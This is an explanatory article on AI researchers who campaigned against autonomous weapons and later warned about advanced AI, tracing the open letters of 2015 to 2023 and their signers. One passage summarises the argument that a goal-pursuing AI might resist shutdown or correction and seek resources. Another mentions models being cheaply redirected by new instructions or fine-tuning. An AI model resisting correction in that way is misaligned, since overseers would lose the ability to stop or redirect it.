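# AI researchers who campaigned against autonomous weapons and then for limits on advanced AI

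## The two campaigns and their open letters

Between 2015 and 2018, more than 3,000 researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics signed public appeals against weapons that choose and attack targets without human intervention. In 2023 a partly overlapping group signed two texts about AI itself. The pause letter asked laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months, and the extinction statement ranked the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton took part in both campaigns.

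Russell is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, and wrote the standard AI textbook with Peter Norvig. Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, co-founded and is president of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that hosted or organised several of the letters. Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal and founder of the AI institute Mila, won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Hinton, an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto, also won the Turing Award and helped introduce back-propagation, the method by which most neural networks learn from their errors.

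### Autonomous weapons and the law of war

An autonomous weapon, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) gives the example of an armed quadcopter that searches for people who meet preset criteria and kills them. The operator supplies the criteria, software matches people against them, and nobody reviews the match before the weapon fires.

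A remotely piloted drone falls outside the definition because a human makes every targeting decision. The 2015 signers excluded cruise missiles for the same reason. Some missile defence systems can detect an incoming missile and fire at it without waiting for an operator, so in a literal sense they select and attack a target, but the campaigners excluded them too. Conn (2018), in *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge*, explained on FLI's behalf that systems which only defend against other weapons do not count, since "lethal" implies killing a human. The 2015 signers had likewise limited their request to "offensive" weapons.

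The campaigners wanted to preserve *meaningful human control*, the standard that a person must make an informed decision about each use of lethal force. People still disagree about exactly what the standard requires.

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, forbids fighters to cause combatants unnecessary suffering or to strike civilians indiscriminately with any weapon, including autonomous ones. Treaties add rules for particular weapons. One of the most important is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which states adopted in 1980. It had 128 parties in March 2025, according to *High Contracting Parties and Signatories CCW*, published by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). The CCW consists of a framework agreement and five protocols, each on a type of weapon, and any party may propose another protocol. According to UNODA's summary,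 the protocol on incendiary weapons forbids their use against civilians, while the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers forbids all use and transfer of them. States agreed on the laser ban before anyone had used such a weapon, and the researchers cited it in 2015 as a precedent.

States have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in Geneva since 2014. In December 2016 they decided to set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts, as the United Nations' *Final report* (2017) records. The group's mandate, quoted in Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, requires consensus, so a few objecting states can hold up a result that most others want. At their review conference in November 2026, the parties did not adopt a mandate to negotiate a treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026)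 attributed this to opposition from the United States and Russia.

### Advanced AI, misuse and loss of control

Advanced AI is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks, or that developers are building to do so. An autonomous weapon does not have to be advanced in this sense. The quadcopter must fly, recognise a target and aim, but it does not have to write software or plan a research programme. An advanced system may also have no weapon attached.

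Two kinds of harm recur in the debate about both technologies. *Misuse* is harm that a person intentionally causes with an AI system. A warlord who sends armed quadcopters after members of one ethnic group is misusing them, and so is a hacker who takes over someone else's weapons, even though their owner doesn't intend the harm. *Loss of control* is harm from an AI system that pursues goals its makers did not intend and that people can no longer correct or stop. An ordinary malfunction is neither. If a quadcopter kills a farmer because its software mistakes him for a soldier, nobody intended the death, but the operator may still be able to switch the weapon off and repair it.

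### Four appeals about weapons, 2015 to 2018

The 2015 weapons letter, the first of the two, appeared on 28 July in Buenos Aires at the opening of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), a leading academic meeting in the field. Its signers asked for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) in Sydney, was one of the letter's organisers. FLI hosted the text, verified the signatures and managed the list. The letter has no named addressee, although *Researchers Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons* (2015), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), described it as a letter to the United Nations.

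Much of the press attention went to Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking, Steve Wozniak and Noam Chomsky, but other signers had more influence within the field. *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015), a notice from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, an advocacy movement already seeking a ban, listed more than 14 current and past presidents of AI and robotics associations. It also listed Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, and 21 of his staff. Russell, who had addressed governments on the subject at a meeting in April 2015, also signed.

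Walsh organised the next letter as well, this time among founders of robotics and AI companies, and released it for the opening of IJCAI in Melbourne in August 2017. The UN cancelled the first meeting of the expert group in Geneva, planned for 21 August, because a few states had not paid their contributions. In the Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017), the founders urged the CCW's member states to find a way to protect people from these weapons. The letter does not contain the word "ban", which comes from the accompanying press release, UNSW's *Killer robots* (2017), in which Walsh, Bengio and Russell each backed international prohibition.

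The press release also quotes Ryan Gariepy, co-founder of the Canadian firm Clearpath Robotics and the first to sign, who distinguished autonomous weapons from "other potential manifestations of AI which still remain in the realm of science fiction". So at least one prominent campaigner opposed the weapons without worrying about advanced AI. Russell and Bengio were on the list from the beginning. Hinton seems to have joined slightly later, since his name appears in FLI's copy but not in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' copy, *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017).

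Bengio and Hinton, who signed the third document, also wrote to Canada's prime minister, Justin Trudeau, on 2 November 2017, with the law professor Ian Kerr and the computer scientists Rich Sutton and Doina Precup. *Call for an International Ban on the Weaponization of Artificial Intelligence* (Kerr, Bengio and colleagues, 2017) asked Canada to become the twentieth country to support a ban and to work with other states on a new agreement. The five wanted Canada to announce its support in time for the expert group's rescheduled meeting in Geneva, due to open on 13 November. Their model was the Ottawa Treaty against landmines, which a Canadian foreign minister had initiated in 1996. The University of Ottawa (2017), where Kerr taught, publicised the letter on 6 November.

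The campaigners turned to their own conduct in a pledge that Tegmark announced on 18 July 2018 at IJCAI in Stockholm. FLI organised it, again with Walsh's help. Signers promised neither to take part in nor to support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons, and they called on governments to adopt laws against these weapons. By then 26 countries had backed some form of ban, according to Conn. Google DeepMind and University College London signed as organisations, and Russell, Bengio, Hassabis and Musk signed as individuals.

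### Two appeals about advanced AI, 2023

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was also behind the pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, a language model that could hold conversations and summarise long documents. The signers asked all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not do so quickly. Press reports again led with the famous names, as in Kahn's *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (2023). Musk's foundation was a major donor to FLI, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

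FLI's selection of prominent signers of the pause letter begins with Bengio and Russell and includes Tegmark, but not Hinton. It also includes Musk, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who had all signed the founders' letter on weapons in 2017.

The extinction statement followed on 30 May 2023. It is a single sentence with no addressee, and it calls only for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority. A different nonprofit organised it, the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, which works on large-scale risks from AI through research and advocacy. The organisation's *Statement on AI Risk* says the text was kept short to make it easier for experts to voice concern about the most severe risks and to let them see how many others shared it.

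All four researchers signed the statement, as did the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the companies whose work the proposed pause would have interrupted. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that no leaders from Meta had signed. The statement came two months after the pause letter, and Goudarzi (2023), reporting for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, called it "yet another warning".

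### How many people signed

Published signature totals for these documents vary by date and source. Some later figures come from running counters in the Future of Life Institute's *Open Letters*, an undated list. Its newest entry is from February 2024, so these figures date from that month or later.

| Document and date | Organiser | Addressee | Request | Signers at launch | Later count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
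| 2015 weapons letter, 28 July 2015 | Toby Walsh and others; FLI as host | None named | Ban on offensive autonomous weapons | CSER: over 1,000 researchers, 28 July 2015 | Campaign to Stop Killer Robots: 3,037 researchers and more than 17,000 others, 15 January 2016 |
| Company founders' letter, 20 August 2017 | Toby Walsh | CCW member states | Protection from autonomous weapons | UNSW: 116 founders, 20 August 2017 | Future of Life Institute: 110, February 2024 or later |
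| Letter to Canada's prime minister, 2 November 2017 | Its five authors | Justin Trudeau | Canadian support for a ban and a treaty | University of Ottawa: more than 200, 6 November 2017 | Kerr and colleagues: more than 650, undated |
| 2018 pledge, 18 July 2018 | FLI, with Toby Walsh | The signers themselves; governments | No part in making, trading or using the weapons; laws against them | Conn: 2,400 individuals and over 160 organisations, 18 July 2018 | Future of Life Institute: 5,218, February 2024 or later |
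| Pause letter, 22 March 2023 | FLI | AI laboratories; governments if laboratories refuse | Pause of at least six months in training systems beyond GPT-4 | Kahn: over 1,100, 29 March 2023 | Future of Life Institute: 27,565, 5 May 2023 |
| Extinction statement, 30 May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | None named | Global priority for reducing extinction risk | Goudarzi: more than 350, 30 May 2023 | Center for AI Safety: names only, no total |

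Even the launch figure for the 2015 weapons letter is uncertain. In a notice that same day, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots reported more than 3,000 signers, three times CSER's number, but its count included "scientists, and related professionals" along with AI researchers. A more informative breakdown from January 2016 shows that AI and robotics researchers made up about 15 percent of the signers. Nineteen months later, the number of researchers had barely changed. Conn (2017) reported over 3,100 in *Leaders of Top Robotics and AI Companies Call for Ban*. FLI's counter has since reached 34,378, but it does not separate researchers from the public, so it cannot be used to measure opinion in the field.

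For the founders' letter, by contrast, a later count is lower than the first. The press release gave 116 founders, while Conn wrote of nearly 100 companies, several of which had more than one founder on the list. The counter's figure of 110 matches neither number and is weak evidence that anyone withdrew.

Signatures on the pause letter came in much faster. Kahn counted over 1,100 on 29 March 2023, and Reuters reported more than 1,800 two days later. The total was 27,565 on 5 May, 87 percent of the 31,810 on FLI's later counter. For the extinction statement, the Center for AI Safety confirmed each signer by email or personal contact.

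## Russell and Tegmark held both concerns from the start

Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark published an article that dealt with both autonomous weapons and advanced AI in May 2014, more than a year before the 2015 open letter on weapons. In the same month, Tegmark and four others launched FLI to address threats to humanity in general. The open letters alone therefore give a misleading order, with weapons in 2015 and advanced AI in 2023. The only sign that weapons came first is that campaigners had approached Russell about them in February 2013.

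### How Russell joined the weapons campaign

In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2022), an essay for the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*, Russell recalled that Human Rights Watch emailed him to ask for his support for a new campaign to ban "killer robots". He was a natural person to ask because he belonged to the organisation's Northern California committee and had worked for more than a decade on ways to check whether states comply with the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The email still puzzled him. Human Rights Watch had spent four decades investigating atrocities committed by people, and now its staff were worried that robots might shoot children playing with toy guns, because a robot lacks the compassion that sometimes stops a soldier.

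Russell replied with a more modest idea, a professional code of conduct for computer scientists, with a rule such as "Do not design algorithms that can decide to kill humans." The code would bind researchers rather than governments, and the signers of FLI's 2018 pledge later made a similar promise about their own work. Russell expected any normal person to agree with the rule, but over the next eight years he found that competing interests matter more than merit in arms control, and that a good argument can even hurt the side that makes it.

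Russell also came to think that focusing on accidental killing, as in the example of the toy guns, was a strategic mistake. Supporters of autonomous weapons can always answer that objection by promising more accurate software. He was more worried about what the weapons would do when they worked as intended.

### The Geneva talk of April 2015

On 13 April 2015 Russell spoke in Geneva at the second informal CCW meeting of experts, which drew representatives from 90 countries. Wareham (2015), in *Report on Activities*, described the week for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which she coordinated. Russell shared the first technical session with Andrea Omicini and Paul Scharre. By his own account, he had to explain what "autonomy" means, judge whether anyone could build the weapons, and weigh the case for and against them.

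He explained autonomy with a chess program. People write and start the program, but nobody tells it which moves to make, and it soon reaches positions no one has seen before. An autonomous weapon likewise acts on what its camera picks up after launch, which the operator did not know when sending it out, and it does not need consciousness or malice to do this.

Russell thought autonomous weapons were closer to being feasible than some of his allies did. Human Rights Watch and a group of 20 Nobel Peace laureates had spoken of 20 to 30 years, but his colleagues in robotics told him 18 months at most, and Britain's Ministry of Defence thought some degree of autonomy "probably achievable now". Russell listed the parts such a weapon needs, all of which existed in 2015: a vehicle, a way to perceive its surroundings, software for tactical decisions, and something to kill with. He thought a weapon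 was in some ways easier to design than a self-driving car, because a car must not make mistakes, whereas a weapon that works 80 percent of the time is good enough for an army, which can send three if it wants to be surer.

Supporters of autonomous weapons argued that wars between robots would spare soldiers. Russell thought that wars end when one side can no longer bear the death and destruction, so a bloodless contest between machines would settle no more than a game of tiddlywinks. He took more seriously the American and British argument that better target recognition would protect civilians. He replied that this holds only if armies use autonomous weapons much as they already use drones. If more parties use them, more often and against other targets, civilian deaths could rise even though each strike is more accurate. This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that only accuracy will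 change, but it rests on a forecast about use that nobody could check in 2015.

Russell doubted that moral arguments would sway governments that distrust one another's morals. He appealed to their self-interest instead, arguing that autonomous weapons would become cheap weapons of mass destruction and so endanger the major powers too.

Seven years later, Russell recalled that he had been extremely popular afterwards with the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela, but not with the Americans and the British, who he suspected wanted to keep their military superiority. The ambassadors' approval is weak evidence that he changed any minds, since Wareham reported that Cuba and Pakistan had already called for a ban in the opening debate. The United States kept open the option of acquiring the weapons, while Britain said it had no plans to acquire them but supported neither a ban nor any other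 new law. In Russell's session, British diplomats asked what to do when every available choice is bad. Wareham's summary doesn't mention any resentment towards Russell, so the evidence for it is his own recollection.

During the session, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a member of the campaign, asked where the AI community stood. Russell answered that the community was forming a position, since silence would put its reputation at risk, and that a ban would not hold back beneficial uses of AI. In July he and Toby Walsh presented the 2015 weapons letter, which FLI had helped to organise. Tegmark announced the letter in *Open letter on AI weapons* (2015).

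### What the two men said about superintelligence in 2014

Eleven months before the Geneva talk, Russell and Tegmark wrote an article for the British newspaper *The Independent* with two physicists, Stephen Hawking and the Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek. The occasion was *Transcendence*, a Hollywood film about a superhuman machine. In *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) listed the dangers of AI in the order they expected them. They put autonomous weapons in the near term and mentioned the calls for a treaty against them. Economic upheaval came next, and further ahead was superintelligence, meaning machines that surpass people intellectually and might repeatedly improve their own design.

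The four then drew a distinction that corresponds to the one between misuse and loss of control. They wrote that the short-term effect of AI depends on who controls it, whereas "the long-term impact depends on whether it can be controlled at all". They thus treated weapons and superintelligence as separate problems with the same underlying technology, though they mentioned in passing that a superintelligent system might develop weapons people could not understand. They asked for research, complaining that hardly anyone outside a few nonprofit institutes was studying the subject seriously.

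It is a little uncertain how far the article represents Russell's own thinking. Häggström (2014), writing on his blog that month, guessed that Tegmark had initiated and written it, because it closely resembled an earlier text by Tegmark on the same theme in content and style. But Russell did sign it, and he had other ties to the subject. When the University of Cambridge (2014) publicised the article, it noted that Russell, Tegmark and Hawking all sat on the advisory board of CSER, the Cambridge centre for existential risks, which are risks that threaten humanity's survival or its long-term future.

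FLI grew out of the same circle. Wilczek spoke at its launch event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on 24 May 2014, according to the Future of Life Institute (2014). CSER's *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014) quotes the founders' aim of "safeguarding life and developing optimistic visions of the future", with attention to new technologies. The mission names no particular technology, and the launch panel discussed personal genetics as well as AI. Weapons became one of the institute's subjects, alongside biotechnology and nuclear war.

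### The January 2015 letter on research priorities

FLI held its first large event, a private conference on the future of AI, in Puerto Rico at the beginning of January 2015. Conn (2015) wrote in *2015*, her review of the year for FLI, that about 80 people took part and that nearly all of them had signed an open letter by the end. CSER announced the letter on 11 January in *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015).

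*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), a letter from the Future of Life Institute, recommends more research on making AI robust and beneficial, and adds that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter is very general and mentions neither weapons nor superintelligence. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory, all signed it, so signing it is poor evidence that someone feared either.

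An accompanying paper is better evidence of Russell and Tegmark's views, because they wrote it, with Daniel Dewey of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The published version, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), lists autonomous weapons among the short-term priorities, under law and ethics. They asked whether such weapons could comply with humanitarian law, whether anyone could define autonomy precisely enough for a ban, and how states would enforce one. They also asked whether the weapons would make governments less reluctant to fight or become a favourite tool of oppressors and terrorists. Six months before the 2015 weapons letter, they still treated a ban as a question for research and did not call for one.

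The long-term half covers superintelligence. A system pursuing a task has a reason to avoid anything that would stop it, including people switching it off or giving it a different task. It may also seek information, resources and freedom of action, because these help with almost any goal. Russell and colleagues wanted research on systems that would not resist correction. They acknowledged that an earlier panel of AI researchers had been sceptical about an "intelligence explosion", in which machines rapidly improve themselves. But they argued that research was worthwhile as long as the probability was not negligible, just as it is worthwhile to insure a home against an unlikely fire.

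The paper uses the phrase "meaningful human control" both for what people might want to keep over weapons platforms and for what they might lose over very capable general systems. A commander might choose to give up control of a weapon, whereas a general system's own behaviour could make control hard to keep.

The paper also contains evidence that part of Russell's concern predates the Human Rights Watch email. It repeats an example from the 2010 edition of his textbook, in which a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible repeatedly dumps out its dirt and cleans it up again. The example shows an AI system doing what its makers asked for rather than what they wanted. It is a lesson in engineering, though, and does not warn about human extinction.

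Weapons campaigners noticed the overlap at once. Heather Roff of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control had given a presentation on autonomous weapons in Puerto Rico. Later that month, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots welcomed both the letter and the paper's section on weapons in *Artificial intelligence research call*.

### Two subjects for different audiences

Russell and Tegmark both worked on autonomous weapons and AI safety during 2015. In January, Russell spoke to about 500 people about the long-term future of AI at a conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, where Human Rights Watch took part in a debate on autonomous weapons. In September, two months after presenting the weapons letter, Russell discussed AI safety in London with an audience that included many members of parliament. Tegmark gave television interviews about the weapons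 letter that year and, as Conn records, spoke about AI safety at a United Nations event in October.

However, Russell often left superintelligence out when he wrote about weapons. In *Robots in war*, for example, an article for the World Economic Forum's January 2016 meeting, he asked readers to imagine an armed drone with a self-driving car's vision and chess software in place of the pilot, then discussed international law, civilian deaths and instability between states. He wrote that such weapons would be "difficult to control", but his reason was that a weapon fighting other autonomous weapons must behave unpredictably or lose. This is a different problem from a superintelligent system that resists correction.

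Russell had a practical motive for keeping the two concerns apart. Journalists kept illustrating the subject with pictures of the Terminator, and readers concluded that autonomous weapons were science fiction, or that the danger lay in Skynet, the computer system in the films that becomes conscious and turns on humanity. In the 2022 essay Russell said that a conscious, malicious Skynet "has never been a real problem". He could say this and still worry about people losing control of a superintelligent AI, because the argument in the research priorities paper requires neither consciousness nor malice, only a goal that the system pursues too well.

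Russell answered the Terminator pictures with a film, *Slaughterbots*, in which tiny quadcopters kill politicians and students. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) paid for it, and it premiered at the CCW meeting in Geneva in November 2017. The Russian ambassador angrily asked Russell why they were discussing science fiction, saying such weapons were 25 or 30 years away. Many of Russell's AI colleagues thought the fictional arms dealer's sales pitch was real. The film has had more than 100 million views, according to FLI's *Our history*. When FLI released a sequel in December 2021, Russell joined a panel discussion about it. His research centre at Berkeley, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), studies how to keep AI systems beneficial, but it also publicised this weapons work, in *Future of Life Institute* (2021).

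### Jaan Tallinn and Anthony Aguirre

Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, was one of two other FLI founders who combined the causes in a similar way. He had already co-founded CSER when he helped to start FLI in 2014. He also funded the Puerto Rico conference, according to CRASSH, a humanities research centre in Cambridge. In April 2024, a year after the pause letter, he gave the opening keynote at an international conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna.

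Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, spoke on an expert panel at the same conference. He has since written *Control Inversion*, a study arguing that superintelligent AI agents would take power from the people who built them. Both men had general worries about AI before they appeared in Vienna, so their concern about superintelligence preceded their concern about weapons rather than growing out of it.

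### Where Russell and Tegmark stand in 2026

Tegmark still campaigns on both issues. On 27 February 2026, after the AI company Anthropic had refused an ultimatum from the US Department of War, he called for a national and worldwide ban on fully autonomous weapons. He argued in the Future of Life Institute's *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War's ultimatum* (2026) that current AI was too unpredictable for such uses, and that even effective weapons could escalate conflicts or reach terrorists. He praised Anthropic and OpenAI for opposing killing without meaningful human control, but wanted lawmakers to act because company policy alone could not protect people's safety or rights.

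The same statement contains the sentence "All AI systems should be under meaningful human control" and adds that this applies especially to systems that could take lives. The 2014 article had placed the two problems in different decades, but Tegmark now put them under one rule, with weapons as the most urgent case.

FLI's other work also addresses both concerns. In September 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be safe and the public strongly supports it. A year later it co-sponsored a forum in New York where ministers and UN officials urged states to begin negotiating a weapons treaty at the CCW's review conference in November. On 28 September 2026, the day it reported on the forum, FLI also issued a statement demanding limits on AI systems that improve themselves.

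Russell's position on autonomous weapons is clearest in the 2022 essay. He preferred a total ban because banning only small weapons would concede that machines may decide whom to kill. A group at Tegmark's house had explored that compromise in 2019. With the Geneva talks at an impasse, Russell expected diplomacy to move to the UN General Assembly, where one state cannot block a decision. He was also pressing the professional societies of computer scientists and engineers to take a position, and had begun assembling a task force on the subject for one of them.

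Russell's interviews in 2026 have concentrated on other dangers. In June he warned that humanity was losing control of AI, according to the German news report *KI-Experte Russell warnt vor Auslöschung der Menschheit* (2026). In October he said he regretted using the term "alignment" for matching an AI system's goals to human ones, according to InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026). He thinks the word leads people to believe that the solution is a machine that knows exactly what they want, which he considers unattainable. He said he first used the term in 2014, which is again the year of the *Independent* article, before the weapons letter.

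The following month, Russell discussed misuse in an interview about open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. Daily Baltic's *Russell warns open-weight AI could put weapons in billions of hands* (2026) reports that he expected people might be able, within a year, to strip the safeguards from such models and use them to make biological weapons. Since nobody can recall software after its release, he suggested building a security lock into computer chips. In both this warning and his case against autonomous weapons, he fears that the means of mass killing will become available to almost anyone.

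### What they gained from the weapons campaign

Tegmark's institute had a broad purpose from the beginning, and the letter on research came half a year before the weapons letter, so it is wrong to say that he carried his concern over from weapons to AI in general. That is partly true of Russell, who was in touch with weapons campaigners fifteen months before the *Independent* article and came into politics through arms control. But he was already thinking about both subjects before he spoke in Geneva, and his worry about machines with badly chosen goals did not come from the campaign.

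Even the contacts mostly passed from FLI's earlier work on AI to the weapons campaign, rather than the reverse. Conn named eight well-known signers of the 2015 weapons letter, among them LeCun, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis. All eight also appear on FLI's list for the January letter on research, and five of them had signed it by 11 January, according to CSER's notice. The Puerto Rico conference had given FLI a network of AI researchers that it could approach again in July. Russell and Tegmark gained other kinds of contacts through the weapons campaign, including diplomats, military officers and arms control specialists.

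FLI had also used an open letter before it took up weapons. The signers of that letter, in January 2015, asked for research, which hardly anyone opposes, whereas the July signers wanted a ban that some governments were bound to resist. The 2023 pause letter is closer to the July letter. Film was a newer tool, and FLI used it again in July 2023 for *Artificial Escalation*, about a race between the United States and China that puts AI into nuclear weapons systems.

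Russell learned about diplomacy largely through failure. He had given dozens of presentations, several of them at the United Nations, and led a delegation of scientists to the White House. In 2022 he judged that policy advocacy, public outreach and small meetings of experts had all produced little progress. He had learned to appeal to national interest as well as conscience, and he had seen the United States and Russia hold up a treaty that many other countries wanted.

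## Why Bengio and Hinton changed their minds and other signers did not

Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton opposed autonomous weapons years before they signed any warning about human extinction. Their campaign against weapons doesn't seem to have led them to the later warning. By his own account, Bengio changed his mind in the winter and spring of 2023 because of ChatGPT, and Hinton's main argument is about how digital computers learn. Other researchers who had signed the same appeals about weapons, including Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton, saw the same systems and were not alarmed.

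### What Bengio believed before ChatGPT

Bengio gave the fullest account of the change in an August 2023 essay on his blog, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He wrote it partly to correct the BBC, which had reported in a headline that he felt "lost" over his life's work, though he had never said so.

Bengio began his research in 1986 and for most of his career gave little thought to its harmful uses. The work was academic, and the results were far below human abilities. In the 2010s, companies took up deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, and he began to think about the social effects of AI, mostly the good ones. He worked on applications in drug discovery and climate change. He also joined efforts to set ethical rules, including the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of AI in 2017 and 2018,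 and from 2020 to 2022 led a working group on responsible AI for the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body.

Bengio's appeals about weapons date from the same period. In a 2017 letter to Justin Trudeau, Kerr, Bengio and three colleagues wrote that weapons without meaningful human control were on the wrong side of "a clear moral line", and warned of wars larger than ever and too fast for people to follow. They objected to this one use of AI but wanted other AI research to continue, and they thanked Trudeau for Canada's investment in the field.

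Two years later Bengio read a draft of *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's book about the danger of AI systems that don't behave as people intend. He followed the argument intellectually, but it did not change his work or his belief that AI research was on a good course. He thought things would turn out well "with some adjustments", such as rules against discrimination and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons. He could therefore support the weapons ban without doubting the field's main goal.

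Bengio listed the arguments that had reassured him, which he said were still common among AI researchers in 2023:

- Human-level AI was decades or centuries away.
- Existing systems were so incompetent that neither misuse nor loss of control felt like a threat.
- Society would enjoy large benefits long before the danger arrived.
- Future AI would probably work quite differently from current systems, so nobody could design safety mechanisms for it yet.

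The other three arguments depend on the first. If human-level AI is close, there is less time to collect the benefits, the incompetence of today's systems is less reassuring, and the dangerous systems may resemble the ones researchers already have. This helps explain how revising his estimate of when human-level AI would arrive could change his whole outlook when Russell's book had not.

Bengio described his earlier beliefs after he had rejected them, and people tend to describe their own changes of mind as tidier than they were. But his account agrees with what he wrote closer to the time. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, a post explaining why he had just signed the pause letter, he said he probably would not have signed such a letter a year earlier.

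### How ChatGPT and GPT-4 changed his estimate

Bengio's first reaction to ChatGPT was to look for its failures. He had spent almost a decade trying to give neural networks the slow, deliberate reasoning that psychologists call "system 2", and ChatGPT's incoherent answers to unusual questions suggested that it was still far from having it. Within a month or two he was more impressed. He now believed, to his surprise, that the best systems had largely mastered language and were more or less passing the Turing test, in which a machine must converse well enough for people to take it for a human.

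GPT-4 followed in March 2023 and was visibly better at reasoning. Bengio thought OpenAI had probably kept the same basic design and mainly used more computing power, more or better data and longer training. He could only infer this, because OpenAI had not published the design. But if he was right, developers could make further progress without a new invention.

Bengio also had a more personal reason to change his mind. For over two years he had been working on a new way to train large neural networks that might supply a major ingredient they lacked, the ability to reason. Other researchers could test ChatGPT as easily as he could, but they had less reason to share his confidence in his method.

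Bengio shortened his estimate from "decades to centuries" to 5 to 20 years, with 90 percent confidence. Counted from August 2023, that means between 2028 and 2043. The remaining 10 percent covers earlier and later dates.

Bengio added two claims to the shorter timetable, because human-level AI arriving sooner would not be frightening if it were easy to manage. First, he argued, crediting Hinton, that AI built on the principles of human intelligence would automatically exceed human abilities. Second, after reading about AI safety during those months, he concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable, although companies and researchers, including himself, were racing to build one.

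Bengio did not think he had proved that a catastrophe would happen. He compared the choice to a disagreement between the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard in 1939, when Fermi put the chance of a nuclear chain reaction at about 10 percent. Fermi thought the conservative course was to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions. Bengio agreed with Fermi's caution about what scientists should claim, but with Szilard about what people should do. The comparison supports taking a 10 percent risk seriously, but it cannot show that the risk from AI is that high. Bengio admitted that there were no statistics on machines more intelligent than people that could be used to estimate the risk.

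### Why Bengio signed the pause letter

Bengio explained twice why he signed, with a different emphasis each time. In the first post, written soon after he signed, he worried mostly about misuse. Machines could now pass for people in conversation, so someone could use them to manipulate public opinion. More powerful tools might also concentrate power in a few people, companies or countries, which he thought would damage democracy, markets and global security. He expected commercial competition to make companies less careful and less open.

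Bengio also raised loss of control in this first account, but less prominently. He wrote that there was no guarantee against someone developing autonomous systems whose behaviour departs from human goals, though he considered such long-term risks harder to predict than disinformation. He said it would be "technically wrong" to claim that GPT-4 would become autonomous, and that the likely danger was what malicious or careless people might do with such tools in the coming years. He distanced himself from much of the writing on "long-termism", the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in decisions today, because distant risks are more uncertain and people are already suffering harm.

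In the August essay, Bengio again put misuse first, with more technical detail. Language models already contained a great deal of knowledge about people and society. A malicious user could redirect an apparently harmless model at almost no cost, and with less skill than before, by changing its instructions or by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a small set of examples. The program AutoGPT had also shown that a chatbot could cheaply be turned into an agent that pursues goals on the internet. Bengio now thought more powerful AI might enable a catastrophe within a few years through carelessness, malice or loss of control.

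In his essay, he first explained why he signed, then described his reading on AI safety and his conclusion that nobody could guarantee control. Loss of control probably came to worry him more in the months after he signed, although he does not date each step.

Bengio did not give the weapons campaign as a reason in either account. He mentioned killer drones once in the first post, when answering people who dismissed fears about AI as science fiction. He cited them, along with discrimination, as examples of harms that researchers had already documented. As a precedent for an international agreement on AI, he chose the regulation of nuclear weapons after the Second World War and did not mention the talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva.

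Bengio wrote in the essay that he had been "wrong and short-sighted" to ignore that AI is dual-use, meaning that people can use it for good or harm. Yet he had already asked his prime minister to support a ban on one of its harmful uses. The two are compatible if he thought in 2017 that the harm came from the weapon and not from the underlying research. He also recalled that before 2023 he had never considered that some knowledge might be dangerous, or that some computer code should not be available to everyone.

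### Hinton's argument about digital minds

Hinton signed the 2015 weapons letter and co-wrote the 2017 Canadian letter. In a comment published with the Canadian letter, he said researchers should "push for positive applications of technology by supporting a ban on autonomous weapons systems". Like Bengio, he treated the ban as a way to keep AI beneficial.

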